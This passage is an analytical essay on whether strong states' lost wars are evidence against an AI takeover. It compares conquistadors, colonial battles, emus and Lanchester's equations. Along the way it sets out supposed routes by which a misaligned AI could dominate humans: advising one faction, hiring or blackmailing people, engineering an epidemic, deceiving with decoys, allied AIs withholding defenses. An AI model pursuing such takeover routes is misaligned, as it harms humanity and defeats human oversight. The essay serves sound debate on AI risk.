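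He did not need to settle this, because he writes about states armed with AGI, not about an AI acting for itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also distinguishes the danger of one state's runaway lead from the danger of a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend.

Weisiger's point about counter-innovation depends on rivals who can keep up, so a lead that widened quickly would weaken it even between states. His point faces a more basic problem if the AI itself is the enemy. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, has one ending in which misaligned AI wipes out nearly all of humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered that defensive technology could make this much harder. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong,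 objects that in the scenario AIs would be the ones developing the defenses, and that the best of them would be allied with each other. They could fail to produce any defense that stood in their way, whereas the engineers who design jammers in Ukraine want to stop the enemy's drones.

Weisiger concludes that the lessons and limits of past wars will still apply, but not all military writers agree. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay from Marine Corps University, argues that war has so far been a purely human creation and that human ideas about it may not fit nonhuman entities. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the same university, imagines an American and a Chinese AGI destroying each other in 2030. Within hours they ruin almost all advanced technology and send humanity back to the seventeenth century, while human governments play almost no part. Nobody in this story is trying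 to govern a hostile population, so the lessons of Afghanistan would not apply to such a war, though the story is not evidence that one could happen.

### Overconfidence, friction and judgment

*Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, uses failed wars to make a narrower point. It warns that wars often begin when an aggressor expects a quick victory, frequently because of a new technology. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914. In Vietnam, the United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong. In 2003, it hoped precision weapons would make Iraq easy, and the invasion did go quickly, but the war continued. Russia may have expected Ukraine in 2022 to go almost as smoothly as its seizure of Crimea in 2014.

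The essay concludes that "some partial advantage in AI" will not make victory quick or predictable. This claim concerns leaders who overestimate a modest lead, so a very large lead could still be decisive. The examples can't supply a base rate of failure, because they were chosen to illustrate failure and the essay acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen.

*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, uses a failed war plan to reason about an AI acting for itself. Elkus describes how Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine largely alone. Putin depended on other people for accurate intelligence, Ukrainian collaborators, and unrest that would weaken Ukraine's government from within. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him, so informants, spies and officers reported what he wanted to hear.

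The nineteenth-century military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the ways faulty information, breakdowns and other people frustrate a plan. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans encounter friction. An AI without a body would have to get people to act for it, and people are good at cheating systems that try to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

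Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories, but his example shows that controlling a large state is not enough if the people carrying out a plan are misinformed or unwilling. Some of Putin's trouble came from subordinates who were afraid to give him bad news, which an AI that relied on copies of itself might avoid. It would still face the other problems as long as it needed people to carry out its plans.

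Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and international security, rejects the idea of a superior AI altogether in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Militaries describe decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lindsay accepts that machines can take over much of the observing and acting. But he borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" and argues that the judgment guiding the whole cycle, including its goals and values, remains human.

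One danger he does take seriously is "stumbling into long bloody wars that AI fails to win." That resembles the Brookings warning, but he does not argue from lost wars. If he is right, there will be no superior AI to resist, and states that use AI will go on losing wars for familiar reasons. Yet an AI might not need to care about a goal to pursue it well, just as a chess engine can beat every human without caring about checkmate.

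### Where people use lost wars against AI takeover

It is hard to find well-known published works that explicitly use Vietnam or Afghanistan to argue against the idea that an AI could take over for itself. Weisiger uses Afghanistan, but the strong actor in his argument is a state. Elkus discusses an AI acting for itself, but his example is the war in Ukraine. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, an early critic of the idea of superintelligence, used the Australian army's failed campaign against emus. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues more generally that intelligence is not enough to win in every situation.

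Informal discussion comes closer, as in a reader's comment on a review in The Argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The reader compares the idea to the American general Curtis LeMay and the air force trying to win wars by bombing. By this reader's count, bombing has won a war only once, and then with the threat of an invasion behind it. The reader doubts that a million Einsteins in a data center would control more of the world than the Trump administration does. This is the skeptical argument in brief. A form of superiority failed to bring control in past wars, so superior intelligence might fail too. The reader does not explain why intelligence should be like bombing, and the argument needs premise 3 for that.

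Those who argue that a superior AI would defeat humanity do not seem to treat lost wars as a leading objection. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the book's chapter "We'd Lose", lists questions the chapter covers, including how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The list does not include why strong states lose wars.

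Philosophers have begun to treat AI as a side in a war, but to ask why a war might start rather than who would win it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, in which two sides fight because something prevents them from reaching a deal both would prefer. He argues that AI and humans would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that they would have trouble making promises the other side could trust.

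A related objection concerns an earlier step, from intelligence to power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that physicists do not run the world. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and finds this more likely than a single AI outwitting humanity. A commenter replies that thousands of nearly identical copies of a far more capable AI, all pursuing the same goals, could get what they wanted in ways that humans could not easily prevent or even notice.

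If Patel is right, an AI must turn intelligence into power, and then power into control, to dominate humanity. The lost wars are evidence about the second step, because the strong actors in them already had armies and money.

In the thread in The Argument, another reader defends the book's view by saying that intelligence is decisive only when the gap is large, and that the gaps between people are usually small enough for other factors to dominate. A skeptic replies that only some large gaps matter a great deal, so the book's defenders need a specific argument about AI and humans. Someone who argues from Vietnam also needs such an argument.

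## Whether the gaps in these wars are too small to inform the case

People who expect a superintelligence to win can accept the whole record of lost wars and still think it irrelevant, because both sides in these wars had human minds. A Viet Cong officer could guess what an American officer would do, copy methods that worked and prepare for the next attack, because the two men thought in much the same way and about equally well. On this view, the wars are evidence of how often people hold out against human enemies with larger numbers and better weapons, but not of how they would fare against an enemy that thinks far better than any human.

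Supporters of this reply argue mostly by comparison. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably suffer a total loss against a hostile superhuman intelligence. He compared the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century," and Australopithecus, a small-brained early relative of humans, fighting Homo sapiens. According to The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly points out how easily a modern military would beat an army from the 1800s. The reviewer prefers to compare parents with young children. A five-year-old who plans to trap her parents in a room and eat ice cream doesn't know enough to see why the plan will fail.

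These comparisons involve different kinds of gap. The child and Stockfish start with equal pieces, so only their skill differs. Australopithecus had a brain roughly a third the size of a modern human's, but it died out long before Homo sapiens appeared, so the two never fought. The armies of the eleventh and twenty-first centuries would have the same kind of brain but differ by a thousand years of accumulated knowledge and industry.

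The comparison between centuries therefore counts against a strict form of the reply, in which only gaps between different kinds of mind matter. If a technological gap between humans can illustrate what a superintelligence would do, then such gaps are relevant evidence. A looser form of the reply avoids this problem by holding that the gaps in Vietnam and Afghanistan, whatever they consisted of, were too narrow. This claim can be tested by looking at what happened in cases where the gap was wider.

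### Weak sides that never fought

A list of wars misses many very wide gaps in power, because a side with no hope often doesn't fight. Germany occupied Denmark within hours on 9 April 1940. That June, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet ultimatums and let the Red Army in. None of these cases meets Arreguín-Toft's requirement of 1,000 battle deaths a year. The fighting between British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s doesn't meet it either. It killed perhaps a thousand people over several years and helped reduce the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred.

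An invented example shows how much studying only wars could distort the results. Suppose a strong state makes demands on 100 countries that it outweighs ten to one. Twenty give in and 80 fight, and the strong state wins 56 of the wars, or 70%. It then makes demands on 100 countries that it outweighs a thousand to one. Ninety give in, and the ten that fight are the ones with mountains, a foreign backer or some other unusual advantage. The strong state wins seven of these wars, also 70%. It got its way 76 times out of 100 at ten to one and 97 times at a thousand to one, but anyone who looked only at the wars would conclude that the larger lead made no difference.

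Some of the missing cases favor the weak side, though. Strong states also leave some weak ones alone because conquering them wouldn't be worth it. Germany drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940 but never used them, so that success for the weaker country isn't on the lists either.

If wide gaps were decisive, weak actors should win less often as the ratio of power rises. No one seems to have published a test of this on Arreguín-Toft's list of wars, and his main results treat every war above the threshold alike. The closest evidence is Lyall and Wilson's finding that a state's material power had no clear relationship with victory over insurgents after 1918, which gives the looser reply no support. But selection could hide a real effect, as in the invented example. Even a perfect test would measure the wrong thing, because it would compare numbers of people and soldiers rather than the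 ability to reason and plan.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Europeans at a time overcame some of the largest states in the world. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as evidence about AI. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he finds them suggestive.

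Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him for a time. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force twice the size of his, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's people then rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders and took the city.

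Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. Manco Inca, a later puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards didn't complete their control until 1572. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

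Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro, and did not expect him to kidnap their emperor. Kokotajlo argues that an AI with a similar advantage might take over without miraculous technology, perhaps by advising one group of humans in a conflict with the rest.

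Anyone who dismisses the American defeat in Vietnam because both sides had human minds should also dismiss Cortés's conquest of Mexico, where the same was true. One could still count Mexico and not Vietnam by assuming that a larger advantage never does worse than a smaller one. If a small edge was enough in Mexico, a larger edge would then be enough too, while the failure of a small edge in Vietnam would reveal little about a larger one. But this works only if Cortés won because of an edge in ability.

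Disease is the most common alternative explanation for the conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor, whose sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured one emperor and fled Tenochtitlán, that it struck his native allies too, and that the city's defenders still fought hard. He adds that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that reading histories of the conquests did not change his overall opinion.

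These answers show that disease was not the whole cause, but they don't show how much skill contributed. An epidemic can damage a state more than its death toll suggests, because it kills rulers and commanders and starts disputes over who replaces them. Kokotajlo himself suspects that disease helped the invaders mainly by creating chaos they could exploit. We shouldn't expect an AI to have similar luck, though it might try to create an epidemic, as the AI does in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional scenario.

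The native allies raise a different difficulty, since by Kokotajlo's figures Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán. One could describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and rivals in which some foreigners took part, and then the weaker side was much stronger than 500 men. Kokotajlo credits the alliances to the invaders' diplomacy. He points out that the Spaniards were also divided, yet no local ruler exploited their quarrels and prevailed.

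His further claim that he did not pick three lucky successes from among many failures is less secure. Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and for more than two centuries stopped the Spaniards from holding the land south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche had no emperor to take hostage, whereas Cortés and Pizarro faced centralized states in which capturing one man could paralyze the rest. The two invaders' success may have depended as much on how their opponents were organized as on their own cleverness.

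The most basic objection to such comparisons, made by a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI, is that Europeans were not smarter than the peoples of the Americas. They brought weapons and diseases, and without their tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. On this reading, the conquests are evidence about technology and disease, and all they show about intelligence is that a side can win without having more of it.

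### Machine guns and spears

The gap in weapons was wider in some colonial battles of the late nineteenth century. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa. The Khalifa ruled an Islamic state that had driven the Egyptians out in the 1880s. Kitchener had artillery, machine guns, modern rifles and gunboats on the Nile. The Khalifa's men charged across open ground, many with swords and spears. About 11,000 of them died, compared with about 50 on Kitchener's side. The Khalifa died in battle the next year, and Britain and Egypt held Sudan until 1956.

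The result at Omdurman supports the looser form of the reply. A force with far better weapons defeated an opponent twice its size in a morning, and lasting control followed. Yet the same advantage did not always win the battle. At Isandlwana in January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, most of them with spears, overran a British camp and killed some 1,300 of its roughly 1,800 defenders, who had modern rifles and two field guns. The British commanders had split their forces and had not fortified the camp. The defeat only delayed Britain's victory, since it sent reinforcements and won the war within six months.

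At Adwa in 1896, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II defeated an Italian-led army of about 17,000 with a much larger force. He had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers. This gives the strict reply some support, because Menelik's soldiers could use a rifle as soon as they owned one, since people with minds like theirs had designed it. A weaker side can narrow a technological gap by buying, stealing or copying technology, but it can't narrow a gap in intelligence that way. Humans might still copy an AI's inventions, or use other AIs to understand them.

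Skeptics can answer that the gaps in Vietnam and Afghanistan were already enormous. The United States fought the Taliban with satellites, armed drones and precision bombs, while the Taliban relied largely on rifles, mines and homemade explosives. American forces were also far more elaborately organized, with a supply system that reached around the world. If a gap of that size did not bring control, skeptics may reasonably ask how much wider it would have to be. The claim that these gaps were too small is hard to refute as long as nobody says how large a gap would be enough. Supporters of the claim could answer that the Taliban also used mobile phones and goods made in other countries' factories, which an eleventh-century army could not have done.

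### Emus, rats and chimpanzees

Conflicts between humans and animals involve a real gap in intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, Cegłowski tells how Australian troops set out in the 1930s to massacre emus with machine guns on trucks. The emus avoided pitched battles, dispersed and won. He tells the story humorously, but uses it to argue that groups of humans with modern technology can lose to much less intelligent creatures.

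In 1932, wheat farmers in Western Australia, many of them veterans of the First World War, asked for help because some 20,000 emus were eating and trampling their crops. The army sent only Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The emus scattered when the shooting started. The soldiers tried mounting a gun on a truck, but it couldn't keep up with the birds over rough ground. When the army gave up in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, so the count may be approximate. If it is right, the guns killed about 5% of the emus.

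Meredith's men had been asked to protect a wheat harvest, not to exterminate emus. The government later offered bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. In the previous century, settlers and seal hunters had wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island without any military campaign. Emus survived on the mainland partly because they had a continent to hide in and killing them all was not worth the effort.

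The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, answers the emu story differently in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argues that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptable side. Humans used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have also learned to modify male mosquitoes so that they father only sons, who pass on the trait, until too few females remain to sustain the population. MIRI infers that human dominance over other species grows with knowledge, and that something superhumanly good at research could increase its dominance faster.

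The direction of change supports MIRI, but MIRI's examples mostly show what humans could do rather than what they have done. A reader's comment in The Argument lists rats, pigeons and poison ivy among the species that people still do not control. MIRI answers that humans could probably engineer a disease to kill all rats if they did not fear the side effects. That may be true, but it implies that the smarter side can hold back for its own reasons and may need centuries of research before it has the option.

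Humans' power over apes is the closest case to the one in dispute. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on LessWrong, argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the numbers were equal. This is surely right today. But Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time it had little power over the survival of chimpanzees as a species. Greater intelligence made that power possible, but it came from tools, farming and industry, which people built up over many generations. Whether an AI could gain power faster depends on how quickly intelligence turns into technology, which we can't learn from the history of chimpanzees.

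### Whether more intelligence keeps helping

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the gap between AI and humans will be wide and that extra intelligence will keep producing extra power. Skeptics of the second assumption suspect diminishing returns, where each increase in intelligence helps less than the one before.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this argument in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks battles, elections and living organisms are too complex for anyone to predict fully, however clever. Smarter people think of better experiments, but they still have to run them, and the results still surprise them. Progress therefore often depends more on time and materials than on thought. Chess is a misleading example because both players see the whole board and know all the rules.

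In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose they double every two days. Cutting the initial error to about a thousandth of its size, which might take immense effort, extends the useful forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. Cutting it to a millionth extends the forecast by 40 days. If a war behaves like this, even a far better planner cannot predict much further ahead.

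However, a planner doesn't have to foresee the whole war if it can react better than its enemy at every stage. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another LessWrong essay, argues that an AI would need only a small, consistent edge in its decisions. It describes a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A top human player is almost certain to beat an average one, because the 12,000 points between them triple the odds eight times, to 6,561 to 1.

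Small edges add up when contests repeat. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. With 1,001 engagements, that chance is more than 99.9%. But American forces won nearly all their pitched battles in Vietnam and still lost the war, so adding up engagements can predict the wrong winner. The essay also undercuts the reply that the gaps in these wars are too small. If a slight advantage in decisions is enough, then wars between humans are relevant, because the two sides' commanders must often have differed at least slightly.

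Cegłowski suggests that a larger gap could make control harder. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier despite being far more intelligent, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. This challenges the assumption that a larger advantage never does worse than a smaller one. MIRI replies that someone with time can train a cat with rewards, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire a person to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats, since they respond to arguments, wages and blackmail. MIRI has the better case here, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while Hawking had no comparable record of how cats think.

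Lee also objects that the gap between humans and AI may be small. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of the best humans and rival companies to match it within months. The best AI would then face humans advised by the second-best, much as a person can avoid humiliation by a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. If he is right, the gap might be no wider than the ones in past wars, and the reply that those gaps are too small to be informative would be much weaker. But this depends on the advising AIs being honest and willing to help, which critics of Buterin's similar proposal doubted.

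### Evidence that survives the reply

Sorting the cases by what separated the two sides shows how little of the evidence concerns intelligence itself.

| Case | What separated the sides | Bearing on a more intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and Afghanistan | Numbers, wealth, technology | Shows what an AI's material lead might fail to achieve |
| Cortés and Pizarro | Weapons and experience, with help from disease and allies | May show the value of cunning, but other causes obscure it |
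| Albuquerque | Ships, guns and experience | Avoids the problem of disease, but he wanted ports, not whole empires |
| Omdurman | Weapons and organization | Relevant once an AI has far better weapons |
| Emus and rats | Intelligence | A wide gap can fail when the smarter side makes a limited effort |
| Chimpanzees | Intelligence and accumulated culture | A wide gap can bring dominance, but it took a very long time |

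No historical case combines a wide gap in intelligence with organized resistance from the weaker side. Animals do not form alliances, study their enemy's methods or sabotage its factories, and the humans who did these things were fighting other humans. History therefore contains no close precedent for a war against a superintelligence, as the strict form of the reply holds. But without a precedent, supporters of that reply also cannot use history to show that the superintelligence would win.

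People who think the gaps in these wars are too small to be informative can still argue from mechanisms that a mind which invents faster, plans better and notices more should win more often. Each part of that argument can be challenged, and some parts can be tested, for instance by measuring how far better planners outperform weaker ones in war games with hidden information and unequal forces. Until someone does this, dismissing the wars mainly removes evidence. Someone unsure whether a superintelligence would win would have no reason to become more confident that it would after learning that Vietnam is irrelevant to the question.

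## Material strength and intelligence as separate quantities

Skeptics who cite Vietnam compare the AI to the United States, and people who reply that the gap between the two countries was too small usually accept that comparison. But the United States was the strong actor because it had more people and soldiers than North Vietnam. People expect a newly built AI to think better than humanity, not to outnumber it, and Arreguín-Toft's dataset doesn't measure how well either side thinks.

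His formula multiplies population by armed forces, so an AI with neither scores zero. Suppose, more generously, that 100,000 copies of the AI are running and each counts as both a citizen and a soldier. The AI then scores 10 billion. Humanity has about 8 billion people and at least 20 million soldiers, so it scores 80 quadrillion even after its total is halved. By this measure, humanity would be eight million times as strong as the AI, whereas the United States was 49 times as strong as North Vietnam.

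The skeptical argument therefore uses "superior" in two senses. Its premises are about sides with more material power, and its conclusion is about a side with more intelligence. The two can come apart:

| Conflict | More material power | Better at thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The United States against North Vietnam | The United States | Neither, by much |
| A rich state with advanced AI against a poor one without it | The rich state | The rich state |
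| A newly built AI against humanity | Humanity | The AI |
| An AI that already runs armies and factories against humanity | The AI | The AI |

Lost wars are most relevant when the AI, or the state that owns it, already has a powerful military. A skeptic can still use them against a newly built AI by arguing that no single kind of superiority is enough to bring control. That may be true, but the argument generalizes from wars that tested only material superiority.

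### The AI as the weak actor

If the AI is put in the weak actor's place, the same wars can be evidence that it would succeed. Arreguín-Toft argues that weak actors win because a well-chosen strategy makes the enemy's numbers less useful. If so, the wars show strategy defeating material power, and the AI is supposed to be the better strategist. This is an inference from the definitions, since no war in the dataset had an AI on either side. But it is a problem for using the wars as a base rate, because the 28.5% that strong actors lost could be a first estimate of how often a superior AI would fail, or of how often a materially weak AI would succeed.

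*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", a name that casts machines as the insurgents. Players acted as a committee of senior American security officials and recommended a response to a crisis. The exercise was meant to prepare governments, so it is not evidence about who would win.

Japan's victory in 1895 and Israel's in 1967 support the reversal better than Vietnam does, because both countries beat enemies that outnumbered them, which suggests that capability can make up for numbers.

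But Japan and Israel also had governments, territory and armies. Most successful weak actors were weak only compared with their enemies. North Vietnam had a large army, which the Soviet Union and China supplied with weapons, and the Taliban had fighters across the Afghan countryside. An AI on rented computers would have none of these, so a ratio that makes it look like a more extreme North Vietnam is misleading.

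Two guerrilla campaigns in Latin America show how much these other assets can matter. Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with 82 men, and only about 20 regrouped in the mountains after the army attacked. By the summer of 1958 he had around 300 fighters, who held off an offensive by more than 10,000 soldiers. The dictator Fulgencio Batista fled on 1 January 1959. Che Guevara, one of Castro's commanders, tried to repeat the method in Bolivia with about 50 fighters. He recruited almost no local peasants, and the Bolivian army captured and killed him in October 1967. The same strategist with much the same plan succeeded in Cuba and failed in Bolivia, though the two countries differed in many ways.

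Castro's victory shows that a group can start with almost nothing and take over a state. But it took him two years, and he needed Cubans to join him and Batista's soldiers to stop fighting. He also had to win only one country. Most weak actors had an even easier task, because they only needed a foreign army to withdraw.

### Hoel's no-win argument

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks an AI starting with so little would lose however clever it was. He doubts that a true superintelligence is possible, but for the sake of argument he assumes one a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. He says people imagine it as the hero of a television series such as Doctor Who, who can think his way out of any trap because the writers have provided an exit. Real situations may not have one, and Hoel compares the AI's position to the Kobayashi Maru,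 a Star Trek training exercise that cannot be won.

Hoel develops the argument through three games, beginning with chess. A top human player could at best draw against a superintelligence with all its pieces. If the superintelligence had only its king and pawns, Hoel thinks even he, an unpracticed player, could easily beat it by trading piece for piece.

Hoel's next example is StarCraft, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and raise armies. He thinks great human players would probably beat a superintelligence consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. It might think a hundred times faster than they do, but its side of the game would not speed up to match. He argues that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because small disturbances grow, information is scarce, and numbers and position matter more.

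Hoel's last game, "Conquer the World", is set in the real world. A lone agent starts with whatever it has at birth and must defeat every nation without dying. Hoel says no strategy wins consistently. It is like a game of StarCraft in which the AI has one drone and human bases cover the rest of the map. An AI that can't predict next week's weather also couldn't foresee what billions of people would do. Hoel adds that an AI with any intelligence would know it couldn't win.

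Hoel is right that no amount of skill can overcome a large enough handicap. By the usual values (nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook), he has removed 31 of the AI's 39 points of material. Leela's matches against Nakamura showed that a much smaller handicap, a missing queen, was enough to cancel its advantage in very fast games. But neither example is evidence of how large a new AI's handicap would be. Hoel's StarCraft estimate is also a guess, and he cites no matches to support it.

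Hoel's point about the weather is weaker. A reader of the essay replies that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast, and that one can often control a system without being able to predict it, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm. The same reader notes that Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great, who came closer than most to conquering the world they knew, were both born princes, which supports Hoel's claim that starting resources matter. The reader also thinks that an AI could survive much more easily than it could conquer the world, and so would have little reason to attempt conquest.

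### Lanchester's square law

Hoel's claim that numbers can defeat quality has a mathematical version. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for two forces shooting at each other. Suppose one side has *A* units, each of which destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and the other has *B* units with a rate *b*. Then:

- *B* shrinks at the rate *a* × *A*
- *A* shrinks at the rate *b* × *B*

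*aA²* and *bB²* therefore fall at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them stays constant. The side with the larger value at the start will still have units when the other has none. This makes a side's fighting strength its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra unit both adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

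*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, applies Lanchester's square law to how AI might change the value of numbers in war. Its example, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, comes from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, because three squared is nine.

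ScienceBlog also describes a battle between 300 robotic fighters with the same ninefold advantage and 950 cheaper ones. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper one has 950², or 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. The better aircraft destroy about 646, a little over two for each one they lose. They would destroy nine for each one lost if the numbers were equal, so being outnumbered also makes each of them less effective.

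This arithmetic seems to support Hoel. An AI outnumbered a thousand to one in weapons would need weapons a million times better to match its opponent. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

Less sophisticated opponents have faced much larger gaps. Under the square law, the numbers and losses at Omdurman imply that each of Kitchener's soldiers was about 390 times as effective as each of the Khalifa's, enough to cancel a numerical disadvantage of almost 20 to 1. This is a rough calculation, because men with swords could not shoot back as the law assumes. But it means the ninefold limit applies to a superintelligence only if humanity would be a sophisticated opponent by its standards. The RAND study was not designed to settle that question. It advises the United States to expect adaptive adversaries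 and not to rely on an unbeatable lead in AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

### Surprise, deception and the choice of when to fight

The square law also applies only when the two forces are exposed to each other, every unit can aim at the enemy, and neither side receives reinforcements, according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025). When soldiers fight hand to hand along a narrow front, most of the larger force has to wait, and Lanchester used a linear rule that multiplies quality by numbers without squaring. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a few extra soldiers can make up for poor fighting skill under the square law but not under the linear one. Under the linear rule, the 300 superb fighters would have a strength of 2,700 against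 950 and would win easily.

A good strategist might therefore look for a fight in which the enemy couldn't use all its aircraft at once. Suppose the 300 fighters catch the 950 in three equal groups, one after another. Each group has a strength of only about 100,000, so the better force wins all three battles and has about 238 aircraft left. The change in timing alone reverses the result.

The Me 262's record also had little to do with a straightforward battle of numbers. *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, a Royal Air Force article, describes how the jet achieved far less than people expected, despite its great advantage in speed. It arrived late in the war, its engines were unreliable, and Germany was short of fuel. Allied pilots learned to attack it during takeoff and landing, when its speed was of little use. The example illustrates the law clearly but does not test it.

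*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists influences on battles that the equations omit, including errors of judgment, broken equipment, intelligence gathering, and luck. The equations also treat quality as fixed, so they can't represent a side that invents a better weapon during the war. Several of these omitted factors should favor the better thinker, though luck doesn't, and a surprise can help either side.

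Deception could help either side. An essay in War on the Rocks proposed "fog of war machines", programs that plan deceptions automatically, and the RAND study takes up the idea. According to ScienceBlog, such a program could direct decoys, send false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite was overhead. The War on the Rocks essay adds that an army could put signs of fakery into its genuine signals, so that an enemy couldn't learn to tell real signals from fake ones. A materially weak AI could use these methods against people, and people could use simpler versions against an AI.

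The RAND researchers doubt that even a superintelligence could always see through such tricks. It can't analyze information it doesn't have, and combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The first reason is stronger, because an imperfect solution to an NP-hard problem can still be useful. Companies find good routes for delivery vans every day, for example, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard. An AI that was usually right about where its enemies were could still have a large advantage.

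### Gaining resources before a conflict

Lanchester's equations take the size of each army at the start of fighting as given. Under the square law, to match 80,000 defenders in the open, each of Cortés's original 500 men would have had to be more than 25,000 times as effective as a defender. The Spaniards' weapons were nowhere near that good, but by the final siege Cortés's native allies had made the two sides roughly comparable in size.

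This is also the main answer to Hoel, who imagines a lone AI at war with all of humanity from the start. Another reader of his essay thinks people are more likely to give AI control willingly, and cites Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, in which people cannot resist letting a superior AI make their decisions. They would come to depend on it as they now depend on electricity. If the AI then turned out to have aims of its own, humans would be the ones in the no-win position.

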